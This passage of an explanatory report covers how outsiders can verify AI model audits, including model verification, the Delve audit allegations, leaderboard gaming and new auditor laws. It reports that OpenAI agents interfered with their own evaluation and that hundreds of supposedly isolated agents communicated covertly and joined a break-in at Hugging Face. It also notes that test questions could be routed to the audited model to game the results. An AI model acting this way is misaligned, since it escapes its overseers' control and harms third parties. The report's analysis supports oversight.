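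Small changes are hard to detect this way. Suppose the audited model's true refusal rate is exactly 97%, and the hospital accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm. The hospital would need about 320 requests to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 94%, and about 2,500 to detect a fall to 96%. If it tested weekly, it should also expect two or three false alarms a year. Tests that compare the wording of answers, or the probabilities that some services report for each token, can need fewer requests because they use more information than whether the model refused.

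The hospital has no trusted copy of Larkfield-3, since Larkfield keeps the weights secret. Corvane could save a large set of the model's answers during the audit and compare later answers against them. It would have to keep the set confidential, because a provider that recognised the test questions could send them to the audited model and everything else to a cheaper one.

A significant difference also does not show what caused it. Larkfield might have replaced the model, compressed it, changed its instructions or only adjusted the misuse filter. Anthropic considers output alone an unreliable way to tell which model is answering. A statistical test is better than a reader's impression, but it gives the hospital only a reason to ask questions. Larkfield would find a failed proof or a mismatched digest much harder to explain away.

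These tests work today on models of any size, without the provider's permission. Ristea and Mavroudis could not tell from OpenAI's own configuration codes whether a model had changed, so outsiders may have no other evidence.

### Anthropic's provable inference project

AI companies have their own reasons to verify which model is running. An employee or intruder who could alter a model's answers before they reached the customer might do a lot of damage before anyone noticed. Anthropic included the problem in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, the company committed to a prototype of "provable inference", a way of signing a model's outputs so that others can attribute them to a specific set of weights.

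The original deadline was 15 May 2026. On 5 May, Anthropic moved it to 30 September to concentrate on other security improvements. On 19 October, it announced that it had broadly achieved the goal. Its prototype runs on the systems that serve real users and checks that outputs come from a particular set of weights. While building it, the company also began signing all model output that passes between its internal systems. The signing has already caught one rare, harmless error.

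Anthropic has renamed its "provable inference" project "inference verification", because it thinks there are several ways to protect a model's output and the old name suggests too narrow an approach. This seems reasonable, since zero-knowledge proofs for all its traffic would be far too expensive. But the new name also covers weaker guarantees. For example, a signature from one of Anthropic's own servers can help the company detect internal tampering, but it does not help a customer who suspects Anthropic of using the wrong model, because Anthropic controls the signing keys.

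The October announcement does not mention giving customers signatures or proofs they could check. FlashProve, released two weeks later, would allow this, but Anthropic demonstrated it on Meta's model, not on Claude. As far as the public record shows, a hospital using Claude still cannot verify which weights produced an answer.

### Which fields each design secures

In the table, "model digest" includes other ways of identifying the exact weights, such as FlashProve's commitment.

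| Design | Fields of the example record | Whom or what the hospital must trust | Size of model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attestable Audits | Model digest; evaluation and version; result | Amazon, and the regulator that approved the secret test | 8 billion parameters, compressed |
| PAL\*M | Model digest; evaluation and version; result | Intel, Nvidia, and everyone with physical access to the server | 8 billion tested; must fit on one GPU |
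| Confidential Blackwell GPUs | None alone, but the TEE designs could use them for larger models | Intel, Nvidia, and everyone with physical access to the server | Up to 397 billion, on one server |
| FlashProve | Model digest, for each proved answer | The mathematics and the checking program | 400 billion |
| Recomputation | Model digest, for sampled answers; result, if the checker repeats the test | The checker, and the record of past answers | Any that the checker can run |
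| Statistical tests | Only indirect evidence about the model digest | The source of the reference answers | Any |
| Anthropic's internal prototype | Model digest, for Anthropic's own use | Anthropic | Models in commercial use |

The issuer and expiry fields still depend on Corvane, and the date can come from a public log.

The test conditions are harder to secure, because verifying the weights does not verify the instructions or the misuse filter. With a TEE, Larkfield can load the instructions and the filter alongside the model and include them in the measurement. With zero-knowledge proofs, the instructions can be part of the question, but the filter needs its own proof, which would take a lot of computation if the filter is also a large model.

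## False evidence behind valid reports, 2025 and 2026

A TEE or a zero-knowledge proof can show that a computer ran a particular test on a particular model, but neither helps if somebody invented the evidence, chose a special version of the model for the test or left out bad results. The signature is genuine in each case, as it was on the altered SolarWinds update. The most detailed recent allegations of this kind come from computer security, where Delve's customers accused the company in 2026 of mass-producing audit reports.

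### What Delve sold

Delve, founded in 2023, sells software that helps companies pass security audits. It raised $32 million in July 2025 at a valuation of $300 million, according to Corporate Compliance Insights. Its best-known service prepares customers for a SOC 2 report, in which an independent accountant gives an opinion on how a company protects data. The report is voluntary, but many large businesses expect one before they buy software. The American Institute of CPAs (AICPA), the US accountants' professional body, sets the rules for these reports.

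A company and its auditor each write part of a SOC 2 report. The company describes its systems and lists its security measures, called controls, and its managers sign a statement that the description is accurate. The auditor must design the tests, carry them out and write the conclusions. In a Type II report, the auditor also checks whether the controls worked over a period, often several months.

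### The allegations of March 2026

In late December 2025, an anonymous sender emailed several hundred Delve customers. The sender said that Delve had left a spreadsheet of confidential audit reports open to the public and that the reports were fraudulent. Delve's chief executive, Karun Kaushik, told customers that the claims were false and their audit reports were still valid. He said human error had exposed a document with links to draft reports.

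Some customers then compared their experiences and, in March 2026, published *Delve* under the name DeepDelver (2026). In the article, based on the leaked files and what they had seen themselves, they alleged that Delve wrote the auditors' conclusions itself, gave customers invented evidence to adopt, and relied on audit firms that signed whatever it sent them.

The author says Delve's platform offered their own company a finished "trust page", a public list of its supposed security measures, before the company had done any compliance work. According to the author, more than half of the measures did not exist. The platform also supplied minutes of board meetings that had never taken place and a standard list of ten risks, which staff could accept with a click. Delve first asked $15,000 for SOC 2, then dropped the price to $6,000 and added a second certification and a 200-hour penetration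 test. Even if the whole $6,000 had gone to the testers, they would have earned only $30 an hour. The author says the company got an automated scan instead of the penetration test, though the trust page listed both.

The author admits that customers shared some of the blame. The author's own company adopted policies it knew were inaccurate, and kept quiet when Delve's software gave false answers to a buyer's security questionnaire. Some buyers never opened the SOC 2 report, but others asked for the penetration test results or the latest risk assessment, and the company lost several deals because it had nothing honest to show them.

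### What "493 of 494" measures

The 575 leaked files were 494 SOC 2 reports and 81 forms for ISO 27001. DeepDelver searched for one standard sentence about security software and found it in 493 files. It found another sentence, with a grammatical mistake, in 492. Corporate Compliance Insights wrote that 493 of the 494 reports were nearly identical, but DeepDelver's count showed only that 493 files shared a sentence. The shared sentences are good evidence that the reports came from one template, but companies can use a template honestly.

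The 259 Type II reports are harder to explain. According to all of them, the auditor could not test the same four controls because nothing had happened to trigger them, as no customer had suffered a security incident, made a significant change to its staff or lost a client. The fourth control concerned insurance, but the conclusion beside it was about something else. The sentence about security incidents was missing the same word in every report.

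If each company independently had a 90% chance of keeping all its clients during the period, the chance that all 259 did so would be 0.9²⁵⁹, or about one in 700 billion. Even at 99% each, the chance would be only 7%. Somebody almost certainly copied these conclusions instead of writing them after a test.

That does not yet prove that the final reports were false, because the leaked files were drafts and might have contained placeholder conclusions for an auditor to replace later. Some files were only trials of the software, filled with random letters such as "sdf", so there were probably slightly fewer real customers than files. WeMoral, which sells whistleblowing software, exaggerated these few trial entries in its article *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker*, claiming that 259 unrelated companies shared the same gibberish.

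The case therefore depends mainly on whether auditors tested anything between the draft and the final report. DeepDelver found drafts that contained the auditor's verdict before the customer had described its systems. The group also compared drafts with final reports that customers had published. In its most detailed example, a company called Ziina, the only difference it found was the audit firm's digital signature. If that was typical, audit firms put valid signatures on opinions that gave very little assurance.

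### The role of the audit firms

DeepDelver alleges that more than 99% of Delve's customers in the previous six months used one of two firms, Accorp for SOC 2 or Gradient for ISO 27001. The leaked drafts already had Accorp's licence number filled in. One draft had another firm's name on the cover but Accorp's number inside, which suggests that someone changed the cover of a finished report.

The group also says that Delve advertised these firms as American although they operated from India through mailbox addresses. If so, Delve misled its customers, but an auditor's location is weaker evidence of the quality of its work than its price. A Gradient director reportedly offered both audits for less than $2,000 in total when a member of the group approached the firm directly. That seems too little to pay qualified people to test dozens of controls.

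An auditor who wants repeat business from a platform has a reason not to fail the platform's customers. Oliver, an accountant, asks in *SOC 2 as a Service or a Scam* who would notice. The AICPA oversees accreditation, state boards license individual accountants, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) steps in when public companies are affected, but responsibility is less clear when a private company shows a report to a private buyer. Oliver compares the case to BF Borgers, an audit firm that the SEC eventually charged over work behind more than 1,500 filings. Inspectors had found deficiencies in 29 of the 30 audits they examined, yet the penalties were small for years.

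### Delve's denial

Delve's *Response to Misleading Claims* rejects the central allegations. The company says it provides software and does not issue audit reports. According to Delve, auditors look at the evidence through a dashboard, test the controls independently and issue the final reports. It says customers can choose their own auditor or one from Delve's network, whose firms other compliance platforms also use. Delve describes the board minutes and policies as templates that customers are responsible for correcting, and says similar wording is normal because everyone works from the same standards.

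The last point is partly right. Companies that follow one standard will list many of the same controls, so identical lists prove little. But the standard does not determine test results. The AICPA's Peer Review Board, which oversees checks on accounting firms, has since issued guidance on this. According to Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*, the board treats engagements with identical reports, risk assessments, sample sizes and testing procedures as failing to meet professional standards. The guidance applies to all firms and is not a finding against Delve's auditors.

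Kaushik and his co-founder, Selin Kocalar, went further in a video on 3 April, blaming "a targeted cyberattack from a malicious actor, not a whistleblower" and accusing the group of fabricating claims and taking data out of context, according to The Tech (2026), MIT's student newspaper. Y Combinator, the start-up programme that had backed Delve, had by then removed the company. WeMoral reports that the founders also apologised to customers in the video and promised free new audits and a new network of auditors. The offer of new audits is not an admission, and how the documents were obtained does not determine whether their contents are true.

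### The legal position in December 2026

As far as the public record shows, no court, regulator or professional body had ruled on the main allegations by early December 2026, but anyone can examine the copied reports behind many of them.

At least one lawsuit names Delve, but it arose from another company's data breach. Intruders took data from Mercor, which hires people to help train AI models. Hausfeld's *Mercor Data Breach* links the incident to LiteLLM, an open-source program. ShowBiz & Sports Lifestyle reported that one of the resulting suits also names LiteLLM's developer, Berrie AI, and Delve, which had certified that Berrie met certain industry standards. ComplianceHub.Wiki identifies the case as *White and Beltran v. Mercor.io Corp., Delve Technologies, Inc., and Berrie AI Incorporated*. The complaint refers to the whistleblower's allegations, but that does not prove them. Even if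 the plaintiffs showed that Delve's reports were unsound, they would probably also have to show that a poor certification contributed to the breach.

WeMoral lists a separate class action against Delve, filed in the Northern District of California on 21 April. The law firm Hausfeld filed a suit in the same court that day and describes it as being about Mercor's breach, so WeMoral may have confused the two.

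In IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), the security specialist Summer Fowler warns that some of Delve's customers could also face criminal liability under US health privacy law, or European fines of up to 4% of their global revenue. These penalties are for mishandling personal data, so a customer whose security was good in practice would be at less risk than one that had relied on the template.

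### Llama 4 and the leaderboards

Real evidence can still produce a misleading result. On Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard run by the company LMArena, visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The votes are converted into a score for each model. When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, it advertised that one of them, Maverick, had scored 1,417, which put Maverick in second place.

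The score belonged to an "experimental chat version" of Maverick that Meta had adapted for conversation. Meta's announcement said so, but the public could download only the ordinary version. LMArena said that Meta should have made the difference clearer, and changed its rules. When LMArena added the ordinary version, it ranked 32nd. The votes were genuine, but the score was mistakenly attached to a version that voters had not rated. A digest of the tested model in the published result would have exposed the substitution.

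Later that month, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported that LMArena let some companies test several unreleased models privately and publish only the results they liked. Meta had tested 27 private versions in the months before Llama 4. LMArena replied that its policy on private testing was public and open to all developers, and that publishing scores for models nobody could use made little sense.

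Private testing can inflate a score even if none of the versions is better than the others. Suppose Larkfield has 27 versions of its model, and each truly refuses 97% of dangerous requests. Some would still score higher than others by chance. On Corvane's test of 1,200 requests, the best of the 27 would score about 98% on average. On a shorter test of 200 requests, it would score about 99%, making its failure rate look about a third of what it really is.

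Developers ordinarily try several versions of a product and release the best, but they shouldn't report the winning score as if it were the only one. Larkfield could avoid most of the distortion by choosing a version, then having Corvane test it on new questions. LMArena's objection is partly reasonable for a model that never reaches the public, but readers still need to know how many versions the developer tested to choose the one it released.

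### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Outsiders can also reach a different judgement when they see what a company left out. Anthropic concluded in a 2026 risk report that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. Misalignment here means that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, examined this claim in October 2026 in *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

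METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm. It gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

METR had seen examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version of the report, and they led METR to believe that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the published report could reasonably have thought better of the monitoring, and would have had no way to discover the mistake.

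The two organisations agreed on the word "low", so an attestation that recorded only the conclusion would have hidden their disagreement. The difference matters because METR's judgement rested mainly on limited capability, and that ground disappears if the next model is much more capable, whereas a judgement based on strong safeguards might survive. Brundage and colleagues want conditions attached to audit findings, and such a change in capability could be one of them.

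One review cannot show how often private evidence is worse than public evidence. Companies may withhold examples for good reasons, such as protecting security methods, and in other cases the private evidence could be reassuring. The public also has to trust METR's reading of the examples. Even so, METR corrected the public account without publishing the confidential material, which is a good argument for giving outside reviewers more than the published report.

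### Why buyers read too much into a certificate

Buyers want to know whether a product is safe, but a certificate usually establishes something narrower. In *Security certification is a snapshot, and buyers read too much into it*, Zorz (2026) interviews Mariia Bakhtina of Masaryk University, who studies this gap. One of her examples is Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of technology products. An accredited laboratory evaluates one version of a product, in one configuration, against security claims that the vendor wrote. "Certified" therefore means that the product met the requirements the vendor claimed to meet, although buyers can take it to mean that the product met every sensible requirement.

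The documents normally explain these limits, but the buyer may not have time to find them. Bakhtina says the documents are often about 100 pages long, and that a purchasing manager without security training could need over an hour just to find the version, the configuration, the level of assurance and the exclusions. The certificate's name fits on a website badge, so more people see the name than the exclusions. Corporate Compliance Insights observes that once a supplier hands over a SOC 2 report, everyone relaxes and moves on.

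A buyer who reads only a product's certificate will miss much of what people have learned about the product since it was certified. In a 2024 analysis, Bakhtina's team matched published vulnerabilities to certified products and found that, excluding smartcards, about six in ten came to light after the certification date. This does not mean that the laboratories did poor work, since a flaw may have been unknown to everyone at the time.

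According to DeepDelver, one of the leaked Delve reports stated that the audit covered security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy, but the tests listed later in the report covered only security. Someone who read only the description could have believed that an auditor had examined the other four subjects.

Corvane's record for Larkfield-3 could mislead the hospital in the same way, because the 97% refusal rate is easy to remember and the limit of one attempt per request looks like a technicality. If every attempt had an independent 3% chance of success, a user who tried 20 times would have about a 46% chance of getting at least one dangerous answer. The attempts would not be independent, because the model may refuse some requests every time and answer others every time. The true figure could be much lower or, if the user learned from each refusal, higher. Corvane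 did not test repeated attempts, so the hospital can't find the figure in its record. The record also doesn't cover whether the model's medical advice is correct, which the hospital might care about more than refusals.

### Registering tests and stating omissions

Singh and colleagues recommended that leaderboards forbid companies from withdrawing scores after submission and set a public limit on how many private versions a company can test. Corvane could apply the first rule by requiring every evaluation registered in a public log to have a result or an explanation of why there is none. Larkfield could still rehearse privately, but Corvane could make this harder by keeping the questions secret. The log would then cover every attempt at that test, but not Larkfield's private tests with other questions.

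A signed statement of omissions would offer more protection. For example, the record could read, "Larkfield commissioned four evaluations of this model between June and November 2026. This record covers one." If Larkfield had actually commissioned six, it would have made a specific false statement that a customer could use against it, whereas silence about the other tests might break no promise. The statement depends on Larkfield's honesty, but lying in writing is riskier than saying nothing, particularly when several employees know the truth.

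The record should state the scope next to the result, for example "97% refused, in English, on one attempt, with the misuse filter on". A marketplace might still shorten this to "independently reviewed", so the hospital should insist on seeing the original. These changes would take almost no effort, and they address the most common problem, which is people applying an honest result too broadly. They would do little to stop someone willing to invent a result.

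### Access to raw records

Auditors can detect invented results more easily when they can see the underlying records, which in Corvane's case are the model's 1,200 replies, the score for each one and the logs of the system that ran the test. A second auditor could rescore a random sample of the replies. If somebody had wrongly marked 100 replies as refusals, a sample of 60 would include at least one of them about 99% of the time.

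Auditors need access to original sources, because an auditor who sees only what a company has prepared can end up carefully checking a fabrication. Delve says its auditors had access to customers' evidence, while DeepDelver says much of this evidence was false before any auditor saw it. Minutes of a meeting that never happened may look perfect on a dashboard, but an auditor could check them by asking two directors what they discussed. In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI interfered with their own evaluation, so an auditor of AI systems also needs records that the models under test cannot change.

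Customers can apply a simpler version of this remedy. IANS recommends that companies ask what their auditor sees and at what stage, confirm that the auditor designed its own tests, and check five to ten randomly chosen controls against the evidence. If half the controls are false, five checks will expose at least one about 97% of the time. If only 5% are false, ten checks will expose at least one about 40% of the time. Spot checks would probably catch wholesale fabrication of the kind alleged at Delve, but could easily miss one altered result.

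Raw records also contain trade secrets, personal data and sometimes dangerous material, so Larkfield could reasonably refuse to publish them or give copies to every customer. Giving a few reviewers confidential access, as in METR's case, seems the best compromise, provided the reviewers can say publicly if the hidden evidence weakened their confidence.

### Protection for people who speak up

The Delve allegations emerged from the leaked spreadsheet and the customers who studied it; no published audit had raised them. WeMoral notes that no Delve employee came forward by name, and argues that a confidential reporting channel could have revealed the problem earlier. WeMoral has an obvious commercial interest, but the argument is reasonable because staff who know which tests a company ran are often the only people who can contradict a false statement of omissions.

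California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most capable AI models, protects certain employees of large developers who report serious safety risks and requires those developers to provide an anonymous internal channel. The law helps with dangers inside an AI company, but it would do less for a customer who finds false evidence, as the Delve group says it did, or for a junior analyst at an outside testing firm. Contracts could help by allowing customers and auditors' staff to report suspected fabrication to a regulator, whatever their confidentiality agreements say.

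Accusers can also be wrong or have a grudge, and a false accusation could ruin an honest auditor. Protection from retaliation should give people a safe way to hand over evidence, which someone independent then has to check. In the Delve case, anonymous customers published evidence and the company published a denial, but more than eight months later no independent body had publicly said which account was right.

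## Who may audit AI developers under the rules of 2026

Corvane could sign its record for Larkfield-3 in November 2026 without holding a licence or appearing on any register of AI auditors. California will require some AI auditors to register from 2029, and Illinois has told developers of the most capable models to commission an outside audit every year. Six large companies have promised the White House that they will hire auditors voluntarily. Browser makers were able to stop trusting Symantec's certificates, but nobody yet has comparable power over a careless AI auditor.

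### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the president's preferred term for AI. Elon Musk represented xAI, SpaceX's AI business. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign.

Companies that train and deploy the most capable models should set up four layers of control, as Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, explains:

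1. Internal controls monitor what the models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they break into computer systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls independently.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the people running the controls and from the internal and external auditors.

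The accord creates no legal duty. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves, although the text allows that governments may eventually turn the measures into law.

On 3 December the companies agreed to some dates. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that they will hire the auditor by 31 December 2026 and have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. They also "aim" to have the board committee meet by the end of January. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could sign a contract on 31 December and release a new model the next day without breaking its promise.

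More seriously, the accord does not define who is qualified to be an auditor, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that two developers could therefore fulfil the same commitment with assessments of very different quality. One might hire a firm to assess safeguards that the firm had helped design. Desai runs a company that sells accredited AI assurance and would benefit from stricter entry rules, but the objection is sound. The reported terms also don't let any outsider disqualify an auditor or stop a company from replacing one whose findings it dislikes.

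### California's register of auditors

California's governor signed two bills on AI auditing on 9 September 2026. One, AB 1405, requires the state's Government Operations Agency to open a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) gives the enacted text.

An audit is covered if it assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs in order to comply with state law. Checking whether Larkfield follows the safety framework it published under SB 53, California's 2025 law on the most capable models, would probably count. Sending Larkfield-3 1,200 dangerous requests and counting the refusals might not, because that tests the model's behaviour. Corvane might therefore be able to keep selling its refusal test without registering, and a firm could try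 to avoid registering by calling its work an evaluation.

To register, an auditor pays an annual fee and supplies its contact details, any accreditations, a description of its services and its standard procedures. The law does not require the agency to examine an applicant's competence first, but it does require registered auditors to assign people with the necessary skills. The agency can also add its own professional standards.

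The independence rules are more demanding:

- An auditor may not accept work if a financial, business or employment tie would reasonably be expected to impair its judgement. Reasonable pay for the audit does not count as such a tie.
- It may not audit anything that it materially designed, developed, implemented or operated for the client. This deals with Desai's example.
- It may not assign anyone who had a material role in the audited subject as the client's employee during the previous 12 months.
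- Nobody working on an audit may seek or accept a job with the client while the work continues.

The final rule on auditors' employees taking jobs with developers they have audited is weaker than earlier drafts, which would have banned such moves for 12 months after the audit. An employee can now finish an audit on Friday and apply to the audited developer on Monday. Employees who hope to be hired by the developer have a reason to write a favorable report.

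The auditor must give its client a report on the audit's scope, results and limitations, including any gaps in the evidence or access the auditor received. The report must also contain a signed and dated statement that the audit followed the law. DigiNotar's audit certificate contained far less information. But the report goes to Larkfield, and the law does not require anyone to publish it. The hospital would have to ask for it, and should insist on seeing the section about limitations. The auditor must keep the supporting documents for at least ten years, so an investigator could later check whether the tests took place.

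Anyone can report a registered auditor's misconduct through the agency's website. The agency may investigate and, if it finds a violation, remove the auditor and refer the case to the state's Attorney General. It must first give the auditor written notice and a chance to correct the problem or contest the decision. Auditors may not stop their employees from reporting suspected violations to the state, or retaliate against those who do. This rule protects junior analysts at testing firms, whom SB 53 leaves out, but only once the firm has registered.

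Licensed accountants satisfy the rules on independence and reports by following their own profession's standards, and the California Board of Accountancy investigates complaints against those in good standing. This exemption spares accountants from following two sets of rules. However, the profession's rules also covered the reports in the Delve case, so the exemption's effectiveness will depend on how well the board investigates.

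The register could be expensive to run. California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) reports that the agency estimated $5 million to $10 million a year for an earlier draft. If 50 auditors registered and their fees had to cover $5 million, they would pay an average of $100,000 each a year. A large accountancy firm could easily afford that, but a small group of technical specialists might not be able to.

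### Independent verification organizations

The other law, SB 813, creates a higher status for AI auditors, that of independent verification organization (IVO). An IVO is an auditor that the Government Operations Agency has designated as having shown expertise in assessing AI risks and choosing assessment methods. By 1 January 2028, the agency must develop application requirements and criteria, and procedures for suspending an IVO or ending its designation. The law sets no date for the first designation.

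The statute, reproduced in full in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), explicitly does not require any developer to hire an IVO or undergo a covered audit before releasing a model. It also gives IVOs no exclusive right to any kind of work. Larkfield could hire an IVO to impress customers, hire an ordinary registered auditor, or hire no one.

The audited company may pay an IVO at reasonable market rates, but neither the payment nor its amount may depend on the audit's result. The company also may not control the IVO. When the agency decides whether to suspend an IVO, it must consider material misrepresentations in audit reports, conflicts of interest, poor documentation and lapses in cybersecurity, among other failings. Cybersecurity matters because an intruder in Corvane's signing system could forge records under its name.

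Each IVO must send the agency and the legislature an annual report on its methods and on any changes in its governance or funding that affect its independence. The report does not have to include audit results, so an IVO that passed every company it examined for years would not have to disclose that in its annual reports.

Earlier drafts of the bill, preserved in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), were much stronger. Under them, the Attorney General would have designated private bodies to certify AI models. If someone sued over harm that a certified model had caused, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the plaintiff showed otherwise. In the final law, an audit's adherence to a recognised standard is relevant evidence in such a case but does not decide it.

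Dropping the presumption removed a strong reason for developers to seek certification. The change was probably still an improvement, because Dutch law gave DigiNotar a similar presumption based on its audit certificate. A developer that gains legal protection from a certificate has a strong incentive to look for the auditor most likely to grant one.

The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed both bills. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), it objected that California would have its own auditing regime while national and international standards were still developing. A developer might then need several audits of the same safeguards. To limit this, SB 813 directs the agency, where practicable, to follow existing audit standards and accept reports prepared for similar requirements. CIO Dive reports that OpenAI supported both bills but would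 prefer a federal requirement. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told the publication that she saw the laws as a first step towards a system with more required audits.

The agency may find it harder to recognise a good auditor. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes that assessors still struggle to build evaluations that reliably measure what they intend, and that experts disagree about which risks matter most. The agency must convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The engineers know the systems best, but their employers will be the auditors' customers. CAs likewise help write the rules for web certificates, but browser makers can impose stricter rules of their own.

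### Illinois, Virginia and the European Union

Illinois went further than California by making audits compulsory. Its SB 315 requires developers of frontier models (the most capable ones) to have an independent audit every year. The law also sets rules on access to the results, how long to keep them and what to publish, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. The coalition is an advocacy group that commented on the bill's wording.

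Before deploying a new or modified frontier model, a developer in Illinois has to issue a transparency report, which it writes itself. Audits follow a yearly schedule rather than the release of each model. If audits were exactly a year apart and a model came out on a random day between them, customers would use it for six months on average before the next audit began.

The two states' laws are also poorly coordinated. Illinois requires audits, and California has detailed rules about who may conduct them, but California's register appears to cover only audits of compliance with California law. If California removed a firm from its register, the firm could perhaps still audit the same developer for Illinois, unless Illinois chose to act on the removal.

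Virginia has not yet decided who may audit. Its HB 797 directs a state commission to study the licensing of IVOs and recommend legislation, which lawmakers could consider in early 2027.

The EU relies more on public authorities. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, but does not require an outside evaluator before release. A voluntary code of practice adds that requirement for companies that sign it, with exceptions, such as when a company has looked for a qualified evaluator and found none.

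The European Commission can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts. Since August 2026, it has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for refusing access or supplying misleading information. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that Europe appointed 60 independent experts in June. Because the Commission chooses the experts, a developer cannot look for lenient ones. However, the Commission may evaluate only a few models, and it does not have to evaluate them before release.

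EU law on medical devices is stricter. A manufacturer generally needs a certificate from an approved outside body before it can sell any but the lowest-risk devices. Whether this rule applied to Larkfield-3 would depend largely on whether Larkfield marketed it for a medical purpose.

### Levels of assurance

None of these rules gives readers a simple way to tell a thorough audit from a superficial one. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for this purpose. At AAL-1, which they describe as the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At AAL-2, auditors have more access to private information, rely less on the company's statements and examine the whole company. AAL-4, which nobody can yet achieve, would let auditors rule out significant deception by the company.

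The proposal recommends AAL-1 as a baseline for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Corvane's test of Larkfield-3 would reach AAL-1 at best, so the hospital should not read it as evidence that Larkfield was honest with Corvane. Stating the level in the record would make this limit clearer. But a company could also display an "AAL-2" badge on its website, and an auditor could claim a higher level than its work deserved.

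To prevent this, Brundage and colleagues want an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke accreditation. They would base it on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the firms that audit US public companies. The case of BF Borgers suggests that inspections are not enough without prompt penalties. A similar body for AI would need to act faster, because an AI model may be obsolete within a year.

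The proposal also goes beyond California's rules. Auditors would choose their own measures instead of just confirming the company's. The company could correct factual errors in a draft but could not influence the conclusions. A major release or a serious incident would trigger a new review. Summaries could be public, with the full report going to the board and sometimes a regulator.

Brundage and colleagues also want waiting periods for people moving in either direction between AI companies and auditors. California's rule covers only people who come from the audited company. Waiting periods make auditors harder to find, because few people have the necessary skills and many of them change jobs. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, discloses that one of its writers now works at Anthropic, another at a California state office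 and one of its advisers at OpenAI. These disclosures show how small the field is, but they are not evidence of bias.

*Frontier AI Auditing* has contributors who work for organisations that assess AI systems, including METR and Apollo Research, and who stand to gain if audits become more common. These contributors also know better than most what current auditors cannot see.

### Quarterly tests of AI agents

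The AICPA, the accountants' body that sets the rules for SOC 2 reports, is developing a scheme with the AI Underwriting Company (AIUC) to offer a SOC 2 examination together with a certification called AIUC-1. According to Desai, the scheme combines accountants' work on a company's controls with technical tests of its AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. The tests are repeated every quarter.

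The accountant and the technical tester each cover something the other would miss. The accountant can check whether Larkfield controls who may switch off the misuse filter, and the tester can find out whether an agent gets around the filter anyway. Quarterly testing also limits how long a result can be out of date. If Larkfield changed its agent on a random day, the next test would come about 45 days later on average, compared with about 180 days for yearly tests.

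Desai acknowledges that the scheme still depends on the people doing the work. A SOC 2 examination is only as reliable as the accountant's tests, which were the subject of the Delve allegations. Desai also warns that smaller developers could be shut out if assurance becomes too expensive, and four rounds of technical testing a year will be expensive.

### OpenAI's credits for METR

METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face incident is a useful test of independence because OpenAI, the company under investigation, supplied AI models used to investigate it. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and METR examined what they had done. Stan reports that METR used about $400,000 of credits for OpenAI's models, which OpenAI provided free. METR also used a model from the same family as one that had taken part in the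 attack.

METR reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and about 700 had joined the attack. An evaluator that wanted to please OpenAI, its sponsor, could have written a much milder report. Credits are also less tempting than cash, because METR could spend them only on running OpenAI's models, and providing them probably cost OpenAI less than the list price.

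One unfavourable report does not prove that the arrangement is safe in general. An evaluator that needs free credits and private access for its next inquiry has a reason to stay on good terms with the company. California's independence rules might not cover this incentive, since they allow reasonable compensation and do not address free computing power.

The evaluator's choice of model could also bias an audit. A model that helps to read thousands of records might overlook behaviour that it would itself produce, or describe it too favourably. This could happen even if METR had no financial interest. Using a competitor's model would reduce the risk, but METR would have to send OpenAI's confidential records to that competitor. An evaluator could instead run an openly available model on its own computers to recheck a random sample, or have people read the sample.

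### Letting the audited company pay

California allows the audited company to pay its auditor, and the accord assumes that each company will hire its own auditor. There are good practical reasons for this. The developer profits from the model, so it seems fairer for the developer to pay than for taxpayers to. Each customer gains too little from an audit to pay for one alone. The hospital in our example could hardly afford to investigate all of Larkfield, and Larkfield would have no reason to let it.

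Companies also pay the accountants who audit their financial statements, and concern for their reputations is supposed to keep the auditors honest. Transparency Coalition cites Arthur Andersen, the accountancy firm that collapsed after approving the accounts of the energy company Enron. The collapse punished a bad auditor, but fear of collapse had not stopped Andersen from approving the accounts.

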